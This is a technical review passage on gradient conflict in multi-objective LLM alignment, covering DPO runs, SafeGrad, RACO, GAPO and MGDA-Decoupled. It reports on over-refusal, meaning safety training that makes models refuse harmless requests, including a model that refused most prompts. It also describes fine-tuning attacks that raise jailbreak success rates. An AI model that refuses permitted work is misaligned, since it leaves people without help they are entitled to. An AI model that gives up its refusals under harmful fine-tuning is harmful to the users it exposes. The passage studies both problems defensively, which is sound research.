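The run described earlier, in which helpfulness training weakened harmlessness, was one of eight by Bhandari and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second, using four pairs of objectives in both orders. During the second stage, they compared the second objective's gradient with the first objective's gradient, which they computed on a fixed batch of the first objective's preference pairs.

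The table gives results for the first objective before and after training on the second. The margin is the average DPO quantity *s*, counted as positive when it favours the preferred answer. A margin of zero and an accuracy of 50% both mean no change from the original model.

| First objective, then second | Margin | Accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (Anthropic data) | 0.925 to 0.707 | 67.0% to 61.4% | −0.004 |
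| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Anthropic data) | 0.731 to 0.228 | 66.1% to 55.4% | −0.007 |
| Verbosity, coherence | 4.048 to 3.776 | 86.1% to 80.1% | 0.000 |
| Coherence, verbosity | 0.925 to 0.720 | 66.0% to 57.0% | −0.002 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 to 16.930 | 95.6% to 95.9% | −0.003 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 to 1.230 | 67.3% to 57.4% | +0.028 |
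| Instruction following, honesty | 8.195 to 15.114 | 85.1% to 87.8% | +0.004 |
| Honesty, instruction following | 5.331 to 13.114 | 82.4% to 84.1% | −0.001 |

On Anthropic's data, helpfulness lost more than two thirds of its margin during harmlessness training. Honesty and instruction following helped each other, and training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy from 50% to 84.3%. The run with the highest cosine, +0.028, also had one of the largest drops in accuracy, even though its average margin rose. Some pairs must therefore have gained a lot while others ended below their starting margins.

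Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that opposing gradients were the main cause of the lost safety, since every cosine similarity between gradients was close to zero. They suggest that the cause may instead be drift in the model's behaviour, or one objective having a much stronger signal than the other, but they call their evidence suggestive rather than causal.

### Why a cosine near zero can mislead

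The measured cosines are too small to explain how much training on one objective hurt or helped the other. If two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.007, a small step on harmlessness lowers helpfulness by only 0.7% of the gain in harmlessness. In the run with that cosine, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97 and the helpfulness margin fell by 0.50, about half as much. When honesty training followed instruction-following training, both margins rose by more than 6, yet the average cosine was only +0.004. Since the cosine was near zero even when both objectives improved this much, it could easily miss opposition too.

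The gradients must have opposed each other at some point, because with small steps, a loss can rise over a training run only if some steps move the weights in a direction that raises it. The first stage is the clearest case, but Bhandari and colleagues didn't measure gradients there. On Anthropic's data, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The model can't have been forgetting an earlier stage, because there wasn't one, so the simplest explanation is that the two gradients conflicted.

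Noise is one likely reason for the small readings. The gradient from a batch is the true gradient plus a random error. Errors from two independent batches leave the dot product unchanged on average, but they make both gradients longer, which shrinks the cosine:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × *r*₁ × *r*₂, where *r* = 1/√(1 + *v*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples in a batch, and *v* is the average squared length of one example's error divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

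*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) allows a rough estimate of *v*. On a set of 100 instruction-tuning tasks, a gradient from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.847 with a gradient from 1,000. If we treat the larger sample as exact, *v* is about 79, which makes *r* 0.54 for a batch of 32 and 0.22 for a batch of 4. With one batch of each size, a true cosine of −0.06 would then be measured as −0.007. If *v* were ten times as large, a true cosine of about −0.5 would produce the same measurement. Preference pairs could well be noisier than ordinary examples, since each pair's gradient depends on the difference between two answers.

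Bhandari and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data with 32 pairs per step and sized the fixed batch to fit in memory. They averaged each cosine over five to eight measurements, which makes the result less variable but doesn't undo the shrinkage. Elich and colleagues also attribute some differences in measured cosines to noisy gradients averaging out.

A cosine of −0.007 looks large compared with chance. The cosine between two random directions in *D* dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*D*, a special case of a theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The LoRA matrices had 83,886,080 entries, so the expected magnitude is about 0.0001, and the observed cosine is more than 60 times as large.

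But real gradients vary mostly along far fewer directions than random vectors do. If there were 20,000 such directions, chance would often produce cosines of about 0.007, positive or negative. *Architecture-driven Shift* (2026) splits a cosine into a part that comes from the tasks and noise that depends on this effective number of dimensions. It argues that the noise is negligible in wide layers, which would make even a small cosine meaningful. The −0.007 result comes from one random seed, with no figures for the variation between measurements, so it's hard to say whether it differs reliably from zero.

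Measuring only the LoRA weights is less of a problem for these runs, because no other weights changed. Bhandari and colleagues also compared the change in the LoRA matrices during the second stage with the matrices' values after the first, and again found cosines near zero. This second check is weaker than it looks, because LoRA normally starts with half of its matrices set to random numbers. Under the usual initialization, these numbers alone would form a vector of length 48.9, and the vectors after the first stage had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. The check therefore mostly compared the second stage's change with the random starting values, not with what the model had learned in the first stage.

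### Fine-tuning on user data

Opposition is easier to detect when new training data teach a model to comply with harmful requests, as can happen when a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient from customer data with the gradient from a trusted set of harmful requests. The cosine between them fell from 0.02 when the customer's data were clean to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all were harmful.

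Wholly harmful data teach nearly the opposite of what the safety examples teach, but the cosine is still only −0.16. A cosine near zero can therefore come from plainly incompatible goals.

SafeGrad uses the same projection as PCGrad but applies it only to the customer's gradient, *u*, and not to the safety gradient, *s*. It then steps against the corrected gradient plus ρ*s*, where ρ is a chosen weight, normally 1. In the two-weight example, with honesty as the customer's goal, the update is (1, 3), the same as from a plain sum with a weight of three on refusal.

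When the customer's gradient *u* conflicts with the safety gradient *s*, SafeGrad raises the weight on safety from ρ to ρ + |cos| × |*u*|/|*s*|. With ρ = 1, gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.16, the weight rises from 1 to just 1.16. The projection therefore has a large effect only when the customer's gradient is far longer than the safety gradient.

SafeGrad's safety loss makes such a difference in gradient length likely. It uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on the trusted requests. Both the loss and its gradient are zero at the start and stay small while the model remains close to the original.

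In the main tests, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, some of them harmful, and the defender had 100 safety examples.

| Method | Attack success, 5% harmful data | Attack success, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
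| Safety instructions added only after training | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad also had the lowest average attack success rate on two other models and two other tasks. Part of the gain comes from the safety loss rather than the projection. With 20% harmful data, attack success was 32.7% when the researchers mixed in safety examples, 11.7% with SafeGrad and an ordinary loss on safe answers, and 4.4% with SafeGrad and the KL loss. With only 10 safety examples, attack success was 31.5% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. The full method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

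Weighting may explain some of the remaining difference. When 100 safety examples are mixed in, they make up only one in eleven training examples. SafeGrad instead computes a safety gradient from a separate batch at every step and gives it a weight of at least one. Comparing SafeGrad with a plain sum of the two gradients, using the same batches and KL loss, would isolate the effect of the projection. The ablations vary the safety loss, its weight and the number of examples, but they don't include that comparison.

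Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the corrected gradient and the safety gradient at exactly zero, as the formula guarantees. The AdamW optimizer then changes the step, so the actual weight update is not guaranteed to have a zero cosine with the safety gradient. In a simplified simulation by Hattler and colleagues, the chance of a conflict-free step fell rapidly when the conflict was severe or the optimizer lagged far behind the current gradients.

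The cosine of 0.02 suggests that clean data don't conflict with safety, but *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports that fine-tuning gradients from harmless maths problems also point against safety. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found conflict at a large fraction of steps with the same sentiment data that Yi and colleagues used, though with a different model and safety loss.

### Choosing data with less conflict

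Fine-tuning on harmless data can severely weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to about 76%. The researchers asked whether avoiding gradient conflict would prevent this.

They ranked the Alpaca examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and a gradient from harmful training data, then fine-tuned on the 100 with the lowest values. They also tried a second published ranking method. They tested the original model and two versions of it with extra refusal training. Both of those versions started with an attack success rate of zero.

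| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The first ranking reduced attack success by 9 to 29 points, while the second helped two models and made the third worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses but isn't necessary for the loss. The results reasonably support the claim that conflict affects the size of the loss, but they don't show that safety would be lost without conflict, because the test removed only the most conflicting examples. The remaining 100 could still oppose refusal, and Guo and colleagues don't report their cosine with a refusal gradient. The ranking also can't account for conflict that developed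 over the 25 training steps.

The fine-tuning damaged more than safety. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The damage to Qwen2.5-7B was more specific to safety, as its MMLU accuracy fell by less than five points while attack success rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. LoRA kept attack success on the original Llama model to only 2.4% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but the rate was 44.8% after 5,000.

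Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Refusals were easy to restore, which supports this. After an attack with 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero. In the version with the most safety training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights.

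Another of their experiments is less informative. They copied the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. The final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore this preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The proposal is also compatible with gradient conflict, because it describes what changed inside the model, and conflict would be a reason why training changed it.

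### Harm without an initial conflict

Springer and colleagues explain mathematically how fine-tuning can erode safety even when it doesn't oppose it at first. They assume that the original model is already optimal for the safety behaviour, so the safety gradient starts at zero and can't conflict with the new task's gradient. They also assume that safety depends strongly on a few directions in the weights, and that curvature in the new task's loss gradually steers the weight updates towards these directions. Under these conditions, they prove that the safety loss initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

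For example, suppose a model has weights *x* and *y*, both starting at zero. The task loss is −*x* − *xy* and the safety loss is 8*y*². The task gradient is (−1, 0) at the start, so training on the task changes only *x* at first. As *x* grows, the task gradient also pushes *y* up. With very small steps, *y* is about *t*²/2 after training time *t*, and the safety loss is about 2*t*⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16. The cosine between the two gradients is about −0.10 at *t* = 0.1 and −0.19 at *t* = 0.2.

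Springer and colleagues argue that gradient-based defenses can't detect this process, but their argument applies to defenses that check for conflict only at the start. In the example, a rule that recomputes the safety gradient at every step, as SafeGrad does, would detect the conflict as soon as *y* moved away from zero.

Safety training can also cause over-refusal through gradients that agree. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied harmless requests that look dangerous. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradient from harmful requests aligned more closely with the gradient for refusing these harmless ones than with the gradient for answering them.

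Suppose the two dot products are 5 and 2. A step on the harmful examples then raises the log-probability of refusing a harmless request by 5η and that of answering it by 2η. The loss on the correct answer falls, so there is no conflict, but the balance still shifts towards refusal by 3η. A check for negative cosines would miss this shift because it doesn't compare the two competing responses. Chen and colleagues' remedy removes the main directions of the harmful-request gradients from the gradients for answering harmless requests. It leaves the harmful-request gradients unchanged, since weakening them could make the model less safe.

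### Conflict in particular attention heads

A single cosine for a whole model can hide conflicts in parts of it. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) computed, for each attention head, the cosine between a gradient for refusing harmful requests and one for answering MMLU questions. They sorted the heads into four equal groups and trained one group at a time for safety, changing only the query matrices, which help determine what each head attends to.

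The table gives each group's average cosine, calculated from the paper's conflict scores, followed by average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics after safety training.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflict | −0.26; 57.3% | −0.14; 52.8% | −0.22; 25.6% |
| Second group | −0.04; 59.4% | −0.02; 54.8% | −0.02; 23.6% |
| Third group | +0.10; 59.2% | +0.04; 52.7% | +0.10; 29.7% |
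| Least conflict | +0.34; 60.5% | +0.18; 73.8% | +0.32; 33.1% |
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 76.9% | 35.5% |

On Llama, the four cosines average +0.035, even though a quarter of the heads conflict quite strongly. A cosine for the whole model would also give more weight to heads with larger gradients. Bhandari and colleagues' near-zero figures could hide similar differences.

Training the least conflicting heads preserved the most ability in all three models. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation between cosines and results, because the researchers chose the groups before training and changed the same number of heads in each. But on Qwen, a random quarter of the heads preserved 70.5%, far more than three of the four groups, so something besides the cosine must have a large effect.

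Cai and colleagues also measured how much each head matters by switching it off, and combined this with the cosine into one score. Across the four groups, the combined score correlated at 0.94 or more with the loss on MMLU relative to the safety gained, compared with between −0.13 and 0.67 for the cosine alone. With only four points per model, these correlations are very uncertain, and the combined score has an advantage because it already includes each head's effect on MMLU accuracy. When the researchers calculated the scores from grade-school maths problems instead, the group with the lowest score was no longer the best to train.

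PCGrad had a larger effect than choosing heads. When Cai and colleagues trained all of Llama's heads, PCGrad raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 59.7% and barely changed safety (90.6% against 89.8%). PCGrad also preserved more ability on Qwen and Mistral, but safety fell by 12 and 14 points. Mistral scored 53.1% on MMLU, above the original model's 47.0%, which suggests that the PCGrad runs also learned from the MMLU questions used for the utility gradient. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra data rather than removing conflict.

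### Protecting reasoning from safety training

Another method applies the projection in the opposite direction to SafeGrad. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models for safety while trying to preserve their skill at mathematics and coding. When the safety gradient opposes the reasoning gradient, the method removes the opposing part from the safety gradient and leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged.

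To first order, the safety part of the update can then no longer harm reasoning, but the reasoning part can still harm safety. If reasoning replaced honesty in the two-weight example, the refusal loss would rise by 3η, as it did when the modified PCGrad left honesty's gradient unchanged. To limit this problem, Sun and colleagues train on the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of that gradient.

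They also prove that the total loss of reasoning performance is at most (*L*/2) Σ η²|*d*|², where *d* is the update at each step and *L* is an upper bound on the curvature. The proof assumes plain gradient steps rather than an optimizer such as Adam.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The safety score comes from BSA, a benchmark that checks whether both the reasoning and the answer are safe.

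| Training | Math-500 | LiveCodeBench | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.8% | 39.8% | 31.7 |
| Without the protection for reasoning | 90.6% | 32.5% | 68.7 |
| Full method | 93.1% | 33.7% | 78.0 |

With the protection, the model solved about 12 more of 500 mathematics problems and scored little more than one point higher in coding. Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the loss in reasoning, but coding accuracy was still six points below the original model's. The largest gain was in safety, which is odd because the projection can only remove part of the safety gradient. The choice of reasoning examples or ordinary variation between runs may have contributed as much as the projection did.

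## Seeking a shared direction in preference training

SafeGrad and SAVeR² each protect one objective from another. Three other methods treat the objectives in preference training more evenly, computing a gradient for each to find a step that improves them all. RACO adapts CAGrad, while GAPO and MGDA-Decoupled adapt MGDA. Each did better than a weighted sum in some of its tests, but it's hard to attribute the improvement to gradient correction because the weighted sum was tuned less in one study, was missing from the main comparison in another, and scored almost as well in the third.

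### RACO line by line

Chen and colleagues, whose *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* supplied the earlier definitions of Pareto optimal and Pareto critical, use that paper to propose RACO. The developer chooses a weight *w*ᵢ for each objective, with the weights adding up to 1, and a constant *c* below 1 that limits the size of the correction. Each training step then runs as follows:

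1. Draw a batch of answer pairs and compute one DPO loss per objective, using that objective's own labels.
2. Compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of each loss.
3. Combine the gradients using the developer's weights: *g*₀ = Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ.
4. Find the coefficients *p*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, whose mixture *g*ₚ = Σ *p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ minimizes *g*ₚ · *g*₀ + *c*|*g*₀||*g*ₚ|.
5. Clip each coefficient by replacing *p*ᵢ with *w*ᵢ if *p*ᵢ is larger, and recompute the mixture as *g*′.
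6. Step against *d* = *g*₀ + *c*|*g*₀| *g*′/|*g*′|.

The method differs from CAGrad only in the DPO losses, the developer's weights and the fifth line. Chen and colleagues added clipping to stop an objective the developer considers unimportant from dominating the correction. With two objectives, the fourth line has an exact solution that needs only a few dot products, so most of the extra computation goes into calculating a separate gradient for each objective.

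The earlier gradients were (4, 0) for honesty and (−1, 1) for refusal. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted gradient is 0.2 × (4, 0) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 0.8). With *c* = 0.4, the fourth line gives coefficients of 0.32 for honesty and 0.68 for refusal. Honesty's coefficient is above its weight, so clipping cuts it to 0.2, while refusal's stays at 0.68. The clipped mixture is about (0.12, 0.68). Rescaled to a length of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, it becomes (0.05, 0.32). Adding this to the weighted gradient gives an update of (0.05, 1.12).

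| Weights (honesty, refusal) | Rule | Update | Honesty loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | Weighted sum | (0, 0.80) | no change | falls by 0.80η |
| 0.2, 0.8 | CAGrad | (0.21, 1.04) | falls by 0.83η | falls by 0.83η |
| 0.2, 0.8 | CAGrad with clipping | (0.05, 1.12) | falls by 0.22η | falls by 1.06η |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Weighted sum | (3.00, 0.20) | falls by 12.0η | rises by 2.8η |
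| 0.8, 0.2 | CAGrad, with or without clipping | (2.15, 1.05) | falls by 8.6η | rises by 1.1η |

Even when the developer puts most of the weight on refusal, CAGrad improves refusal and honesty equally. Clipping restores most of the emphasis on refusal and still improves honesty a little.

With the weights reversed, clipping makes no difference. The fourth line puts the whole correction on refusal, and the fifth cuts that coefficient from 1 to 0.2. But the last line uses only the direction of the mixture, and 0.2 × (−1, 1) points the same way as (−1, 1). The final update is 0.8 times the honesty gradient plus 1.05 times the refusal gradient, which is the same direction as a weighted sum with weights of 0.43 and 0.57. Refusal's influence on the update can therefore exceed the 0.2 cap on its coefficient. The refusal loss still rises, as it would for any *c* below about 0.66.

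### Helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails

Chen and colleagues trained four models of about 4 billion parameters each for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. The models were the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The base versions first learned to answer questions by training on BeaverTails examples. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of the two DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. They ran every method with the same five weights on helpfulness, from 0.2 to 0.8.

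Separate reward and cost models scored the answers, and the researchers plotted the trade-offs. They report that RACO achieved a better trade-off on every model. For Qwen3 Base and Gemma 3 Instruct, they say that only RACO consistently improved results on one goal without sacrificing the other.

GPT-5.1 also compared the answers directly, considering both goals but prioritizing harmlessness. The table shows RACO's win rate, so a figure below 50% is a loss for RACO.

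| Weight on helpfulness | Opponent | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Base | Gemma 3 Instruct | Gemma 3 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Weighted sum | 63.9% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.2 | AMoPO | 78.9% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | Weighted sum | 50.6% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | AMoPO | 59.0% | 49.4% | 47.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.8 | Weighted sum | 53.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| 0.8 | AMoPO | 66.3% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 76.5% |

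RACO won 18 of the 24 comparisons. All six losses were on Qwen3 Base and Gemma 3 Instruct, the same two models for which the researchers call its trade-off uniquely balanced. Their explanation is that when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness, but the judging gave harmlessness more weight.

The win rates are also noisy. Each equals a whole or half number of wins out of 83, the number of deliberately provocative prompts that *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* reports for the Safe RLHF test set. With 83 prompts, two equally good models would often produce a win rate anywhere between 39% and 61%. By that standard, RACO clearly beat AMoPO in six of 12 comparisons and the weighted sum in only three, and none of its losses was clear. Its average win rate against the weighted sum was 57%, which suggests a modest advantage overall, but on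 Gemma 3 Instruct the average was 50.4%, which suggests almost none.

The models' sample answers can differ greatly. In one example, a user was planning to break the brakes on someone's bicycle. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the Gemma 3 Base model trained with AMoPO praised the plan, while the one trained with RACO told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person. The model trained with the weighted sum advised against acting alone but treated the problem as one of bicycle maintenance. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate RACO's advantages, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

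### What the correction adds to a weighted sum

Using the same five weights for every method doesn't make the comparison fair. In the worked step, RACO with a weight of 0.8 on honesty moved in the same direction as a weighted sum with a weight of 0.43. The two methods can therefore reach different trade-offs at the same nominal weight even if neither is more efficient. Comparing whole trade-off curves helps, but only with enough points to show where the weighted sum's curve lies.

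RACO also had an extra setting to tune. Chen and colleagues tuned *c* for each model family and settled on 0.4 for Qwen3 Instruct, 0.7 for Gemma 3 Instruct and 0.8 for the two base models. A weighted sum is RACO with *c* fixed at 0, so it had one run, while RACO's result was the best of several. Giving the weighted sum as many runs to search over weights and learning rates would bring the comparison closer to the standard set by the image and translation studies.

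The theory gives little reason to expect RACO to reach a better solution than gradient descent on the weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that with a small enough learning rate, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of that loss, where its gradient is zero. Gradient descent is also a method for finding such points. If RACO does better, the reason must be the path it takes, where it is when training stops, or which critical point it reaches. All three are possible in a neural network, but the theorem doesn't imply that any of them will favour RACO. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no equivalent result for small batches.

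The paper's small example shows how much the stopping point can matter. It has two prompts on which the objectives always favor opposite answers, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Training | First loss (weight 0.05) | Second loss (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
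| CAGrad with clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Here the weighted loss has a single minimum, where the first loss is about 3.00 and the second about 0.05. After 100 steps, the weighted sum had almost reached it, while the other two methods were still approaching it. Their results look more balanced only because training stopped early. Clipping doesn't reliably protect the less important objective either. After one step, the first loss had risen to 1.51 with clipping, compared with 1.47 for the weighted sum.

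With two objectives, clipping can reduce the weighted loss faster than unclipped CAGrad does, according to a second theorem. The guarantee improves as the correction points more closely along *g*₀. In the ideal case, the correction points exactly along *g*₀ and the update is (1 + *c*)*g*₀, which is an ordinary weighted sum with a larger learning rate. So by this measure, clipping helps by bringing CAGrad closer to the weighted sum it was meant to improve on.

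The ablation fits this account. The researchers removed clipping while training models to write summaries that were both good and short. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad gave a large share of the correction to the objective weighted 0.2, and clipping improved the results on both objectives. Clipping had the greatest effect at these extreme weights and a smaller effect near 0.5. The researchers didn't repeat the ablation on helpfulness and harmlessness.

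The summary experiments do provide some evidence for RACO itself. RACO improved both objectives, while the weighted sum and AMoPO generally improved the one with more weight at the other's expense. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the labels for quality and brevity disagreed. The researchers scored each pair from 0 to 1 on both objectives, and when the labels disagree, the two scores add up to 1. A joint improvement must therefore have come from the pairs where the better summary was also shorter. Training with RACO apparently gained more from these pairs, although the weighted sum might have done the same with a different learning rate or weight.

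### Rescaled gradients in reinforcement learning

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) applies MGDA to reinforcement learning with separate reward models. Plain MGDA improves conflicting objectives equally, which can hold back one that still has far to go. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length raised to a power *p* before applying MGDA. Each objective then improves in proportion to its gradient's length raised to *p*.

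In the two-weight example, the honesty gradient is 2.83 times as long as the refusal gradient, so honesty improves 2.83 times as much as refusal with *p* = 1 and eight times as much with *p* = 2. For two conflicting gradients, *p* = 1 gives the same direction as Nash-MTL, and *p* = 2 gives the same direction as PCGrad. The method assumes that an objective with a longer gradient needs more work, but a gradient would also be longer if the reward model produced larger numbers.

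To save memory, the researchers compute these weights from only the last layer's gradients. The guarantee of a shared improvement therefore covers only that layer, so an update could still harm an objective through conflict in earlier layers.

They trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF both in training and to score the results below. "Adaptive reward weights" is an earlier method that adjusts the weight on each reward during training.

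| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

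Training on one objective interfered severely with the other, and the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, and did better than plain MGDA on both. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, which it hadn't trained on, GAPO with *p* = 1 scored 12.56 for helpfulness and 9.82 for harmlessness, compared with MGDA's 10.90 and 8.22. GPT-4o, which judged answers to 129 ordinary and 83 provocative prompts, also rated GAPO with *p* = 1 above Safe RLHF. It rated GAPO with *p* = 2 well below *p* = 1, although their reward scores were much closer.

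However, the main comparison doesn't include a fixed weighted sum, even one with equal weights. The researchers used fixed weights only when testing P-GAPO, a version that lets the developer set priorities. P-GAPO rescales every gradient to length one and adds them using the chosen weights. It doesn't look for a shared direction, so it can worsen an objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the less important objective gets worse whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25.

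P-GAPO mostly did better than a weighted sum of the rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in a summarization test, where RACO's advantage was largest at extreme weights. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of training, so there is no simple rule yet about when correction is most useful. P-GAPO's gains also aren't evidence for MGDA, since they came from controlling the lengths of the gradients.

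### Weights based on the remaining loss

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, argue that rescaling every gradient to the same length discards useful information about how far each objective has to go. Their method, which works with DPO, divides each gradient by its current loss and uses MGDA to find the weights *c*ᵢ:

minimize |Σ *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ/*L*ᵢ|, where no *c*ᵢ is negative and they add up to 1

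It then applies these weights to the original gradients and steps against Σ *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. An objective gets more weight if its gradient is small relative to its loss, which the researchers treat as a sign that it's far from finished.

They first tested the idea on a problem with two weights and two losses. The losses share a minimum, and one has a steep, curved valley. MGDA-Decoupled came close to the minimum in 265 steps. The version with unit-length gradients took 319 steps and weighting the losses equally took 1,201, while plain MGDA stalled. Because the losses share a minimum, this tests speed and not how a method handles a real trade-off.

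The case for MGDA is clearer when most objectives agree. Suppose four objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and harmlessness has (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is (3.4, 0.8), and a step against it raises the harmlessness loss by 1.4η. MGDA gives harmlessness as much weight as the other four combined. The resulting gradient is (0.2, 0.4), and a step against it lowers every loss by 0.2η. A developer could get the same direction by giving harmlessness four times the weight of each other objective, but would have to know in advance that the other four all conflicted with it.

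MGDA-Decoupled doesn't always keep this protection, because it calculates the weights for one set of gradients and applies them to another. For example, suppose the usual gradients are (4, 0) for honesty and (−1, 1) for refusal, and the losses are 4 and 1. Dividing the gradients by the losses gives (1, 0) and (−1, 1), for which MGDA's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Applied to the original gradients, these weights give an update of (2, 0.4), which raises the refusal loss by 1.6η. Dividing the weights by the losses before applying them would have given (0.2, 0.4), which lowers both losses.

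The problem disappears when the losses are equal, as they are at the start of DPO. The trained model is still identical to the frozen copy at that point, so every objective has a loss of log 2 and MGDA-Decoupled takes the same step as plain MGDA. The language-model experiments didn't include plain MGDA, so it's unclear whether dividing by the loss helped.

Those experiments used UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has four answers with ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers trained for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, making a preference pair whenever two answers had different ratings on an objective. They used harmlessness to illustrate the method but didn't train for it. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives Gemma-2-2b's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

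| Training | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| One preference from summed ratings | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| More weight on higher losses | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| MGDA, unit-length gradients | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

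MGDA-Decoupled scored highest on three objectives, but it led equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points. It was the only method to improve overall quality by a statistically significant amount over the original model, gaining 2.3 points. This doesn't show that it beat equal weights, which would take a direct test of the difference between the two. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the version with unit-length gradients did slightly better than MGDA-Decoupled on every objective except instruction following.

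Vári-Kakas and colleagues may have given the methods little conflict to resolve. Bhandari and colleagues found that honesty and instruction following helped each other on the same dataset. The Vári-Kakas team also trained gently, making one pass through the data with a fairly strong penalty for departing from the original model, which they needed to keep training stable. Adding harmlessness as an objective would be a more demanding test.

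### Ranking objectives instead of balancing them

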